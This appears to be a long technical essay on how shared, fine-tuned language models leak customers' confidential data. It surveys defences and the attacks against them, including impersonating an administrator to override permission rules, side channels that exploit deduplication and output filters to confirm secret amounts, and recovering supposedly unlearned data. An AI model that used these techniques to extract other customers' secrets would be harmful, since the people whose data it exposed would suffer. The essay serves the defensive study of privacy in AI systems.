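*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026), by the same team, tested a way to hide such statistics. A fine-tuned ChatDoctor model received further training that rewarded it for making half of the patients it invented female, whatever the true share. The attacker's average error in estimating that share rose from 3.5 percentage points to 17.4 with one training method and 13.6 with another. Always guessing half would give an error of about 13 points. The quality of the model's medical answers barely changed.

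The protection was weaker against attacks it was not trained against. With differently worded openings, the attack's estimates were off by only 11.7 and 7.6 points, and the word-frequency attack's by only 6.9 and 8.2. The provider also has to decide in advance which statistic to hide, and each of 40 firms may need a different one hidden. Differential privacy offers limited help here, as the team notes from earlier work. It is designed to hide the effect of one contribution, but a proportion depends on all of them.

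### Facts in other words

A search for copied text would miss a paraphrase such as "settled for a little under four million". It would also miss a fact that no single document states. For example, Firm A's covering letter might name the parties, its invoice might give the date, and an internal memo might mention the amount. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026), Zhu and Yang argue that a model can build up knowledge of a person or organization from scattered mentions like these, even if it can't recite any of them.

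Zhu and Yang's test uses only generated text. The questioner supplies a few clues about a person, asks about that person using techniques from police interviewing, and measures how closely the answers agree in meaning. A classifier then predicts whether information about the person was in the training data. The AUROC reached 97% for people. It was lower for organizations, which Zhu and Yang attribute to more diffuse knowledge about them. Firm A's corporate client may therefore be harder to detect than the client's chief executive.

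A positive result shows that the model has probably trained on something about the client, but it doesn't verify any particular answer. Zhu and Yang's theory also assumes that a model never states a true fact about somebody absent from its training data. But a model can sometimes guess a settlement amount, so Firm C would still want to compare the answers with the base model's.

### Why removing names leaves the know-how

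De-identification removes the details that link a record to a person, but a trade secret often names nobody, and its value comes from competitors not knowing it. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) illustrates this with a manufacturer that gives an AI provider twenty years of equipment-failure records, operating manuals and troubleshooting guides. Before training on them, the provider removes employee names, customer identifiers and serial numbers.

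A competitor would gain little from learning that a certain machine failed at 3:17 on a Tuesday afternoon. It would gain a great deal from learning that a particular combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history tends to precede a failure by three weeks. To predict the text of the logs well, a model has to learn exactly this kind of relationship:

*p*(failure within three weeks | vibration, temperature, maintenance history)

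Deleting the serial number leaves the lesson intact because the number is in neither half of the expression. Brown adds that the categories a company uses to sort its failures can reveal what it has learned, as can a manual that sets out its approved method. Combining many records may also expose a pattern that is hard to see in any one of them. Brown calls it a "knowledge leak" when another manufacturer gets a better system this way without receiving the documents that improved it.

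Firm A's negotiating files have the same weakness. Even if an engineer replaced every party, date and amount with a placeholder, the files would still show which concession came first and how the insurer replied.

A good way to negotiate an exclusion is harder to protect than a settlement figure, which the provider could remove with little loss. Methods like this help make a pooled tool worth paying for, so a filter that removed them would remove that benefit too. Brown argues that a contract should specify what the provider's system may learn, because clauses on data ownership and deletion don't cover it.

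Brown's manufacturer is hypothetical and doesn't measure how much one company's method would affect a shared model. Barbero and colleagues used extracted training examples to restore most of a model's general ability. Their experiment shows that know-how can be passed on through a model's outputs, but it doesn't show that one contributor's know-how is. If 39 other firms make their concessions in the usual order, their examples may outweigh Firm A's in training. The model is more likely to retain Firm A's method if that method applies to a rare situation that the other firms' files never cover.

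Companies are already willing to pay for de-identified business records. Brown points to Google's plan to buy data from Spirit Airlines for $10 million, reportedly including years of internal communications and operating records. Google has said the material could be useful for training AI models.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, two mathematicians had a dispute with OpenAI over a possible leak of this kind. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating privately, had spent about a year working on the equations of fluid flow. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether those equations can break down, with the fluid reaching infinite speed in a finite time.

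Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a published approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who looked for a breakdown by applying an outside force to the fluid. Most experts leave that force out when they state the problem, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several AI models and put all their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. On August 15, they found a breakdown of the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids, under a smooth outside force.

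OpenAI gives its side in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, its staff heard a rumor that two of the Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. By September 5, about 10,000 agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge released their Euler result late on September 7 and that OpenAI's announcement followed 12 hours later.

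OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, according to Scientific American. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said that its model had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, and OpenAI's Euler result requires no outside force. OpenAI says in its own account that the proofs "differ significantly".

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI answered that the model did not look up user data. Buckmaster asked again about training and got no answer. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as writing "I do not know whether our data was used" and then "I am not accusing anyone of anything." Buckmaster had not seen OpenAI's proof at the time, so the statement is evidence about dates and conversations but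 can't show where the proof came from.

OpenAI said in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem, according to The Next Web. But OpenAI also said in the announcement that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

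The next day, September 9, OpenAI went further in a statement to the New York Times, which Smithsonian Magazine also reports. OpenAI said it was "impossible" that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months had influenced the system, through training or otherwise. This is a substantial denial because the two months include the August breakthrough. But it doesn't cover the earlier part of a year's work, anything Alpöge typed, or any data that OpenAI derives from usage without keeping the prompts, so both statements can be true.

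It isn't clear whether OpenAI's default promise not to train on business customers' data covered the drafts, because Buckmaster paid for the tools from research funds, which could mean a business account or a personal one. De-identifying the drafts would have done little to protect the ideas in them, since a proof strategy is just as useful without its inventor's name.

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on September 13 that there was no evidence that the pair's private work had been used to train the model. Neither side appears to have published anything since that would settle the question.

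### Telling the explanations apart

A similar route could have reached OpenAI's proof in several ways, and different evidence would support each.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage through weights | Training records that include the drafts, or oddities found only in the drafts turning up in the agents' work | A model trained without the drafts finds the same route as readily |
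| Rumor | Staff messages or prompts that steered agents toward the pair's method | Agents settled on the method before staff gave any hint |
| Direct access | Logs of a person or agent opening the Codex sessions | Complete logs, checked by an outsider, with no such entry |
| Independent discovery | Agents' messages that develop the method from published papers | Steps that appear in the unpublished drafts and nowhere else |

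OpenAI says a rumor prompted its effort, and knowing only that a problem has been solved is a reason to spend more on it. It is less clear whether the rumor also conveyed the method. Buckmaster found the use of an outside force suspicious because almost nobody else was pursuing that route. But OpenAI says it gave separate groups of agents every official version of the problem, including the two that allow a force. Its agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they may have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. It is therefore quite plausible that they discovered the method independently.

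Human choices still shaped the search. After the Euler result, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The prompts from those days would show whether anyone nudged the agents toward the pair's approach. OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all of those prompts.

The dates don't rule out leakage through the weights. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28, two weeks after the Euler breakthrough, and switched the agents to a more fully trained version partway through the effort. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without anything derived from the pair's Codex use and give it the same problem several times, but this would be enormously expensive. A cheaper test would be to search the agents' 2.7 million messages on Navier–Stokes for the drafts' mistakes and peculiar notation. Shared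 mistakes would be stronger evidence of leakage than shared correct steps, since two correct proofs by the same method are bound to have many steps in common.

Buckmaster and Alpöge can supply the dated drafts for such a comparison, but OpenAI holds the training records, access logs and agents' messages. Firm A would be in the same position if its negotiating method turned up in Firm B's drafts, and it would first have to find out that it had.

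## Separate weights for each customer

The most direct way to keep Firm A's settlement out of Firm B's drafts is to keep it out of the weights that Firm B's requests run through. The provider freezes one base model, with weights *W*, and trains a separate adapter on each firm's documents. If Δ(A) and Δ(B) are the adapters for the two firms, then

Firm A's requests run through *W* + Δ(A)

Firm B's requests run through *W* + Δ(B)

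The second line doesn't depend on Firm A's documents. Firm B would get the same drafts with the same probabilities if Firm A had never uploaded anything, so the counterfactual memorization of Firm A's figure in Firm B's model is exactly zero. Firm C can do no better than guess the figure, even with a million prompts. This holds only if the provider loads the right adapter every time and *W* contains nothing from Firm A's files.

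### A request, step by step

When a lawyer at Firm B sends a request, the service first authenticates her, checking who she is and which firm she works for. No arrangement of weights prevents failures at this step. An intruder with her password would get Firm B's adapter, and a lawyer who has moved from Firm A to Firm B could go on drafting with Firm A's adapter if nobody closed her old account.

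The service then chooses an adapter. The safest method is to use the identity from the login to look up the adapter in a table that lists one per firm. If the service instead accepts an adapter's name in the request, Firm C can enter the name of Firm A's adapter.

Other failures can happen without an attacker. When an adapter fails to load, the software might use the one still in memory from the previous request. Servers also process many customers' requests together to save computation, so the program has to match each request in the batch to the correct adapter. If it reuses intermediate results for requests that begin with the same text, it has to keep a separate set for each adapter. Mistakes in these steps are ordinary software errors, which an engineer can find by logging which adapter served each request, and then fix.

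Finally, the model generates the draft. Even with the right adapter, confidential information can leak between lawyers within Firm A, and the retrieval index and the other data stores around the model need their own separation.

### Routing with a secret key

*Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes LOCKET, a system that builds the choice of adapter into the model. An authorized request begins with a secret key, which the model reads as a single special token. The base model processes the key, and a small trained network called a router uses the result to pick one adapter. The system then removes the key and generates the answer. If the key is missing or wrong, the router picks a "defended" adapter trained on text with the personal details masked.

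The model reads from left to right, so its internal state at the key's position depends only on the key and the start marker before it, and nothing a user types afterwards can change which adapter is chosen. Shaaban and Elmahallawy tested this with 3,922 prompts, including attempts to trick the model, and all went to the intended adapter. They also tried each of the 128,259 tokens in the vocabulary in place of the key, and only the real key opened the unmasked adapter. A key has 20 letters and digits, which allows about 2¹¹⁹ possibilities.

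The paper's closest experiment to the case of the 40 law firms used three adapters, one trained on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, one on Yelp reviews and one on Enron emails. The attacker had a passage with a name masked and picked the candidate name to which the model gave the highest probability. The table shows how often that name was correct.

| Source of the masked names | Court adapter | Yelp adapter | Enron adapter | Defended adapter |
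|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgments | 29.41% | 7.69% | 10.42% | 11.69% |
| Yelp reviews | 6.67% | 28.89% | 6.90% | 5.08% |
| Enron emails | 8.00% | 3.92% | 40.62% | 6.06% |

With an adapter that had never trained on a collection, the attacker still picked the right name 4% to 10% of the time, presumably by guessing from context. With the adapter that had trained on it, the rate was 29% to 41%, so routing a single request to the wrong customer's adapter would expose a good deal. Smaller adapters leak less. In another test, the attacker's accuracy with the correct key rose from 19.6% to 34.6% as the adapter's inner dimension (8 in the earlier example) grew from 4 to 16.

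LOCKET's fallback would be a poor choice for the law firms. In this experiment, the defended adapter was trained on masked text from all three collections, which makes it a pooled model. Masking also hides names better than it hides whether a document was in the training data. In a membership inference test on the court judgments, an adapter trained on masked text still gave an AUROC of about 63%, compared with 69% for the unmasked adapter and 50%, or chance, for one trained with differential privacy. A provider that can't identify who is asking should return an error or use the base model without an adapter.

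A stolen key works until the provider revokes it. Shaaban and Elmahallawy leave attackers who probe the router adaptively over many turns to future work. They present LOCKET as an addition to ordinary access control. But if a provider already authenticates its customers, a lookup table does the same job with no trained component that could fail, and adding a 41st firm takes one new row instead of a retrained router.

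*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman et al., 2025) also relies on separate weights. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) groups it with methods that fine-tune several adapters on data for different permissions. The boundary therefore depends on choosing the right adapter there too, and a wrong choice would expose whatever that adapter had memorized.

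### One model that follows permissions

Some researchers keep a single set of weights and steer the model according to who is asking. When a prompt states the asker's permissions, the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) shift in a consistent way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PERMIT*, found that 13 of the 3,584 dimensions in one Qwen model captured 80% of this variation. Their method adjusts the activations *h* along a few such directions:

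*h*′ = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*Mz* + *b* − *z*), where *z* = *Rh*

*R* extracts the directions related to permissions, *M* and *b* are small sets of numbers trained for each permission level, and α sets the strength of the push.

They tested this on questions about hospital records placed in the prompt, and counted answers that disclosed more than the asker was entitled to. When they only stated the rules in the prompt, a Llama model leaked in 9.0% of cases and a Qwen model in 42.2%. Steering reduced these rates to 0% and 2.5%. When the prompts also included attempts to make the Llama model ignore the rules, such as claims of administrator privileges, it leaked in 1.0% of cases with steering and 14.0% without.

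Zhang and colleagues steer the model's activations without any training. They compute the average activations for each department of a company, then shift the activations for each request toward the average for the asker's department and away from the others. If the activations are too far from the permitted region, the system refuses to answer. In tests on invented company data, attackers who impersonated another role succeeded 8.4% to 10.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% to 31.0% when the rules were only in the prompt.

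This is a real improvement, but it isn't enough to separate rival firms. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, and Firm C can make far more than ten. The boundary depends on a learned tendency in a model that every customer uses, and when that tendency fails, the model still contains the information and can reveal it. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend their method as a supplement to existing access control.

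Neither team tested secrets that the model had memorized. The hospital records were in the prompt, where a provider could have protected them by leaving them out. Zhang and colleagues used public models that had not been trained on the invented company data. It is not known whether steering would prevent a model from revealing a settlement figure stored in its weights.

Steering seems better suited to use inside Firm A, as a second barrier between lawyers and files they are not allowed to see. A failure there would still be serious, but the information would stay within the firm.

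### What separation costs

Storage is the smallest drawback of separate weights. Two LOCKET adapters and the router add 0.79% to 1.34% to the base model's weight count. The router is about the size of one adapter, so each adapter adds roughly 0.3% to 0.4%. Forty adapters would take up between a tenth and a fifth of the base model's space, whereas 40 fully fine-tuned models would take up 40 times the base model's space.

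Training 40 separate adapters need not take much more compute than one large training run, since the 40 small runs together cover the same documents. Maintenance is more of a burden because each adapter is fitted to a particular base model, so a provider that moves to a newer base has to retrain and recheck all 40.

The more serious drawback is lower quality. A firm with three shipping contracts gets an adapter trained on only those three, and a new firm gets the base model alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate adapters "fragment" what a model could otherwise share, but they didn't measure the loss.

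The closest measurement comes from Shaaban and Elmahallawy, who retrained their adapters on 10% to 100% of the court judgments. The model stopped getting better at predicting such text at about a quarter of the data, which is 1,250 examples if the full set was the 5,000 they used elsewhere. This is encouraging for a mid-sized firm with a large archive. But it is little help in judging how well the method would work for a firm with a few dozen agreements, or whether a model that predicts legal text well also drafts a good salvage clause.

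A provider can recover some of the shared learning without sharing secrets, for example by fine-tuning the base model on published contracts or licensed documents and then training each firm's adapter on top. Ensembles with private voting, a form of differential privacy, might recover more. But most of the rare knowledge that makes pooling customers' data attractive is in the confidential files, so it is lost under strict separation.

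### What the shared base already contains

Every firm's requests run through *W*. If *W* contains the $3.8 million figure, all 40 firms can reach it, however carefully the provider separates the adapters.

The base model shared by all the adapters could easily contain customer information. Suppose the contract-drafting company spent two years fine-tuning a model on customers' pooled documents before it switched to adapters. That model drafts better than the public one it started from, so an engineer might well freeze it and use it as the base. Starting each new adapter from a copy of an older customer's adapter would also carry over customer information, on a smaller scale.

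Later training doesn't reliably hide earlier training data. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who could query only the fine-tuned model could still infer which records were in the original training data. The attack needed the model's probabilities, and the paper tested it mostly on image classifiers. It worked even on some models fine-tuned with differential privacy, because that guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data.

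*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that later fine-tuning can make old data easier to extract. The team used six small models that had learned which email address belonged to which person at Enron. Further training on Wikipedia text made the models worse at supplying the addresses. The team then fine-tuned adapters without using any real private records, and the models correctly supplied 6 to 21 more addresses out of 100.

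A control experiment makes this result convincing. In one model, the adapters raised the number of correct addresses from 42 to 63. The team then attached the same adapters to a matching model that had never trained on those 100 addresses. That model gave 13 correct addresses both with and without the adapters, presumably by guessing from people's names. The adapters had therefore made the first model more likely to produce what it had already learned, rather than better at guessing.

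Firm A's figure may be harder to recover than an email address. The gain shrank sharply when Li and colleagues replaced the addresses with random strings unrelated to the names, and a settlement amount is much more like a random string. The attacker in this experiment could also fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, while Firm C can only upload documents and read drafts.

Unlike pooling, separate adapters let Firm C run training on the shared base with only its own documents. This is harmless unless the base contains other firms' files, in which case Firm C's adapter might make those files easier to extract, even if Firm C doesn't intend it to.

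### The dispute over revived books

The best-known evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can do this comes from copyrighted books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 to turn plot summaries into full prose. After training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone, the models reproduced passages from books by other authors. Across the study, fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85% to 90% of a book, and the longest unbroken copied passage was more than 460 words.

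Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, accepts that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized earlier and that the long copies are genuine, but objects to the headline figure. That figure counts every run of five matching words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt, while researchers normally require about 37 words before they call a match memorization. The prompts were also detailed summaries, half as long as the excerpts and in the same order, so a capable model could produce some five-word matches just by rewriting the summary.

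One version of the paper breaks down the matches by length. In books by other authors, 76.6% of the matched words came from runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% came from runs of at least 50. The models matched about 49% of the average book, so those long runs covered roughly 3% of it. The share was much higher for some books, such as Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, where long runs from GPT-4o covered 68.9% of the text.

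Cooper also wanted a negative control, such as running the same procedure on books published after the models were trained. Liu and colleagues do report a chance level of about 11%, the share of words that matched when they compared the models' output for one book with an unrelated book. But the prompts didn't summarize the unrelated book, so the comparison doesn't measure how many matches a summary of the right book would produce by itself.

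*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a stricter test that pairs each book with a similar control book from outside the training data and counts only passages that score higher than anything in the control book. By this standard, *Killer Instinct*, one of the books tested, showed effectively no memorization.

Parts of this dispute don't apply to customers' secrets. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments alone cost about $11,500, and points out that a reader could buy the books for far less. Firm C can't buy the settlement figure anywhere, and in a large lawsuit it might be willing to pay that much for it. The minimum length doesn't apply either, because "$3.8 million" would fail a 37-word test even if the model produced it every time. For a secret that short, convincing evidence comes from comparing the model with one that never trained on the secret, as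 in the Enron experiment.

A provider that has already trained a model on its customers' pooled data should therefore attach new adapters to the original public model, even though the model trained on pooled data drafts better.

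## Cleaning data, unlearning and filtering outputs

A provider that keeps one pooled model can still make leaks rarer by cleaning the firms' documents before training, retraining the model afterwards not to disclose confidential information, and checking each draft before a lawyer sees it.

### Removing personal identifiers

Most providers would start with scrubbing, in which software finds personal identifiers and replaces them with placeholders such as PERSON. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports that detection systems often combine fixed patterns for data like card numbers, models that recognize names, and classifiers that flag sensitive text.

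These tools vary in accuracy even on easy cases. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares four of them on 1,773 hand-labeled documents. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool, caught 97% of the documents containing a Social Security number. Google's tool caught 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. None of the four could detect seven of the eleven types of sensitive information that the labelers had marked.

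In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) used Presidio to scrub medical and legal conversations before fine-tuning. It left nearly half of the mentions of places unmasked, and it masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth. The scrubbing also taught the model to write placeholders. When a task required a name or other detail the user had supplied, 15% of the legal answers and 36% of the medical ones contained a placeholder instead. A model trained on the original text never made this mistake, which in a drafting tool would produce contracts with placeholders where names belong.

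A bigger problem for Firm A is that "$3.8 million" doesn't identify anybody. The detector in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) covers 12 categories of structured identifiers, and even a perfect detector of that kind wouldn't flag a settlement amount.

Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, tested whether scrubbing training records prevents this kind of leak. They made up 100 patient records, each containing an invented drug name such as "Mabsartinib", and mixed them with 5,000 other synthetic records. Some of the 100 appeared once and others up to 64 times. They then fine-tuned adapters for two open models and measured the probability each model assigned to the drug names. Scrubbing left the drug names in place, and the models trained on scrubbed records generally leaked them about as much as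 models trained on the originals.

A rule that masks every sum of money would catch this figure, but not a planned merger or an unfiled patent. It might also miss "a little under four million", because free text can state the same private fact in many formats, as Smith, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023) note in *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models*.

### Rewriting the records

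Zhao and colleagues had more success when another AI model rewrote each record before training. They told it to substitute plausible fictional details for any that were rare enough to identify the patient. In their example, it changed the patient's name, birth date and address, and replaced "Mabsartinib" with imatinib, a real drug, but kept the common diagnoses.

Models trained on these rewrites predicted unseen records almost as well as models trained on the originals, but assigned much lower probabilities to the secret drug names. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, this held even for records that appeared 64 times. Asking for a plain paraphrase worked less well, because a faithful paraphrase still contains the secret.

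This suits the settlement figure, because a model can learn drafting just as well from a contract with a made-up price as from one with the real price. But the provider would have to specify what counts as confidential in a legal file, and a rewriter that changed only names and amounts would leave Firm A's negotiating method intact. Because the rewriter may miss some secrets, the provider can also search the rewritten text for passages from the originals. *OneShield* (2025), which describes a set of safety filters for language models, reports using such text matching to keep clients' confidential content out of synthetic training data.

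### Removing duplicates

Since repetition strengthens memorization, providers also remove duplicates. A program can look for runs of tokens that recur exactly in different documents, or compare whole documents and keep one from each group of near-copies. If Firm A's archive contains its settlement agreement 16 times, deduplication can reduce that to one. The program has to catch near-copies too, because they also cause memorization, according to research that Zhao and colleagues review. Even after deduplication, a model can memorize text that appears only once, as happened with many of the Enron phone numbers.

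Deduplicating across firms also creates a new way to leak information, as Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*. What the program deletes from Firm C's upload depends on what Firm A uploaded. Firm C can submit passages that would be deleted only if Firm A's files contain a particular text, then test whether the model trained on them. This is easier than looking for Firm A's text directly, because Firm C can design its passages to be easy for the model to memorize.

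In a version for text, the attacker knows the words on both sides of a missing detail and has a short list of possible values. The attacker submits a set of overlapping passages for each value. Deduplication cuts up only the set with the correct value, which leaves a string in the training data that reveals the value.

Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication, because leaving duplicates in is the greater risk. A provider could avoid this attack by deduplicating each firm's upload separately, but documents held by more than one firm would then stay duplicated. Separate deduplication also matters for differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the model. In a test on images, when the data was deduplicated first, a nominal limit of 3 was really at least 22 (lower numbers mean stronger protection).

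### Using only text that several firms share

A stricter rule admits a passage to training only if several firms have uploaded it. For a passage *g* of *n* tokens, the provider counts the firms whose documents contain it and keeps it if

number of firms with *g* ≥ *t*

With *t* = 5, the rule would keep "in full and final settlement the Company shall pay" and remove a longer passage that ends in "$3.8 million". It doesn't depend on anyone recognizing a secret. It has to count firms rather than copies, because Firm A alone may have 16 copies.

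The passage length *n* must be large enough to include the words around "$3.8 million", because that figure by itself probably appears in many firms' files. The threshold *t* matters too, because the lawyers on the other side of the settlement hold the same agreement and may use the same tool. With *t* = 2, Firm C could also supply the second copy itself by uploading the clause with a thousand different amounts. Only the version with the correct amount would match Firm A's files and survive. Debenedetti and colleagues exploited the same kind of dependence between uploads. A higher threshold would force Firm C to find accomplices.

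The rule also removes most of what makes pooling valuable. It would exclude the only salvage agreement in the archive and any clause that one firm drafts better than the others. The remaining text would resemble a book of standard forms, which the provider could license without using any client's files.

### Training the model against disclosure

Some remedies change how the model is trained. One method, Goldfish, leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss, and leaves out the same tokens each time a passage is repeated. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, it preserved quality but protected the drug names poorly. Slack and Al Moubayed added a term to the loss that discourages the model from matching short runs of tokens in the training text. This reduced word-for-word memorization by up to 40%.

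In their study of names in hospital records, Szep and colleagues compared four remedies, including differential privacy, UnDial and regularization. UnDial is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to match its own predictions, but with lower probabilities for the sensitive tokens. Regularization applies the same idea during fine-tuning.

The fourth was direct preference optimization. After fine-tuning, the team gave the model pairs of passages, one with the real personal details and one with those details masked, and trained it to prefer the masked one. The standard penalty for such a pair is

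−log σ(β[log(*p*(masked) / *p*₀(masked)) − log(*p*(original) / *p*₀(original))])

Here *p* is the probability given by the model being trained, and *p*₀ is the probability given by the model before this stage. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls the strength of the training. The penalty falls as the masked version gains probability relative to the original.

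The table shows results for the discharge letters. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plan matches the doctor's in meaning. The other columns come from the easier test, which supplied the first letter of each name. Figures for the smaller Llama model are averages over repeated runs, and those for the larger one come from a single run.

| Training | 1 billion weights: task score | Correct completions | Different names | 8 billion weights: task score | Correct completions | Different names |
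|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.719 | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.739 | 48 | 29 |
| Differential privacy | 0.701 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.715 | 50 | 29 |
| UnDial | 0.700 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.635 | 51 | 22 |
| Preference training | 0.721 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.701 | 3 | 3 |

In the smaller model, the best remedy reduced correct completions by 40%, but the number of different people named hardly changed. In the larger model, preference training nearly eliminated correct completions but reduced quality moderately, and differential privacy had no effect on the number of correct completions.

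Regularization is missing from the table because the team didn't include it in these runs. In a single run of the smaller model, it raised correct completions from 91 to 6,841. Szep and colleagues attribute the increase to conflicting training objectives. Another possible factor is that ordinary fine-tuning didn't train this model to write names, while the added penalty trained it to predict them.

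Differential privacy did best on a broader measure, which counts any name from the letters, even if it belongs to a different patient. Szep and colleagues report a reduction of over 60%, which fits their main run, where the number of different names fell from 4,453 to 1,589. Averaged over the repeated runs, the reduction was only 36%, compared with 31% for preference training. Differential privacy's lead was much clearer without the first letter as a hint, with a reduction of about 75%.

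They also call training with differential privacy unstable, because it often needed larger batches, higher learning rates and more time, and its results varied substantially between runs. Yet in the repeated runs, its task score varied less than any other method's. The main difficulty may be finding settings that work.

The two methods applied after fine-tuning gave more consistent trade-offs across the three data sets. On the financial documents, differential privacy reduced accuracy from 87% to 75% and hardly changed the number of names recovered. Preference training reduced accuracy to 79% and cut the number of names recovered by 27%. On the pathology reports, where there was almost nothing to leak, the task score fell from 0.86 to 0.55 with differential privacy and to 0.72 with UnDial.

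For Firm A, the problem with both methods is that somebody has to mark the sensitive text first. Szep and colleagues trained on some names and tested on others, so what the model learns can carry over to new names. But they had no examples of confidential sums, and a provider that relies on a personal-data detector to make its training pairs wouldn't have any either.

### Why a suppressed secret can come back

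A model that no longer outputs a secret may still contain it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a model until it could reproduce invented details of 400 people, including birth years, blood types and Canadian postcodes. They then applied five unlearning methods to some of these details.

Several of the unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which reverses training by adjusting the weights to make the true answer less likely. The model then ranks the correct characters as least probable, which makes them easy to find. A model treated with one such method answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but Hu and colleagues recovered about 97% of the postcode information by picking the *least* probable letter or digit at each position.

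Another method trained the model to answer "I don't know". On a scale where 0 is perfect recall, its error on birth years rose to 0.82. When the researchers restricted it to digits that could form a valid year, the error fell to 0.03, so the model had learned to refuse but still retained the birth years. In the same tests, a model retrained without the details to be forgotten showed only small fluctuations around chance.

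The postcode test covered only five people, and the team needed token probabilities, which Firm C doesn't have. But generated text can also reveal a badly suppressed figure. In the earlier example, the base model wrote "$3.8 million" about once in 300 attempts, so about ten appearances would be normal in 3,000 drafts. If the drafting tool never wrote it in that many, its absence would suggest that the figure had been suppressed.

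*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that recovered supposedly forgotten information simply by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) add in *Position* that a small amount of further fine-tuning can bring it back. Later fine-tuning also revived old Enron addresses, and *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect for personal details that nobody could extract at first. A provider that updates its pooled model every month would have to repeat its tests after each update.

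### Blocking drafts that match the records

The last chance to stop a leak is while the model is generating text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that checks each new token. If the token would complete a run of, say, ten tokens that also occurs in the training data, the system sets its probability to zero and picks another.

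To make this fast, they stored the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table of fingerprints that never misses a stored run but occasionally flags one that was never stored. For 800 gigabytes of training text, the table took up 40.5 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes if it held only runs that occurred more than once. The smaller table would be of little use to a firm whose secret appears in only one document.

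The filter blocks all exact copies but misses almost everything else. Suppose the tool is about to write "in full and final settlement the Company shall pay $3.8 million". The dollar sign would complete a ten-token match, so the filter blocks it. The model then outputs its next most likely token, perhaps "USD", and continues with "3.8 million". The filter lets this through because no run of ten tokens matches.

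Ippolito and colleagues found that models, without being prompted to, made small changes to memorized text that got it past filters for exact matches, such as writing "&" for "and" or changing the punctuation. Users could also prompt a model to make such changes. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, had a filter that blocked long matches with public code, but Copilot still reproduced a famous function when the prompt gave the variables French names.

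Blocking shorter matching runs would catch more paraphrases, but it would also stop every firm from writing "$3.8 million" in its own contracts. Even at ten tokens, the filter would block boilerplate, which a drafting tool is supposed to copy, so the provider would have to exempt text that many firms share.

Another model can check a draft for its meaning instead of its wording. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tested this on assistants that remember earlier conversations, and found that it reduced disclosures but increased refusals of legitimate tasks. The checking model would also need information about Firm A's settlement to recognize a paraphrase of it.

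Worse, a filter can confirm that a record exists. Firm C could type the clause several times with a guessed amount and ask the tool to continue the pattern. A capable model will normally repeat the amount. If it repeats $3.7 million and $3.9 million but never $3.8 million, the filter has revealed that $3.8 million is the real amount. If Firm C had the right wording and a thousand plausible amounts to test, it would need about a thousand requests.

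Debenedetti and colleagues used this trick to recover about 90% of 1,000 secret cryptographic keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. They had added the keys only to the filter's table, and the models had never trained on them. A provider that adds such a filter to a model that hasn't memorized the settlement figure could therefore create a leak.

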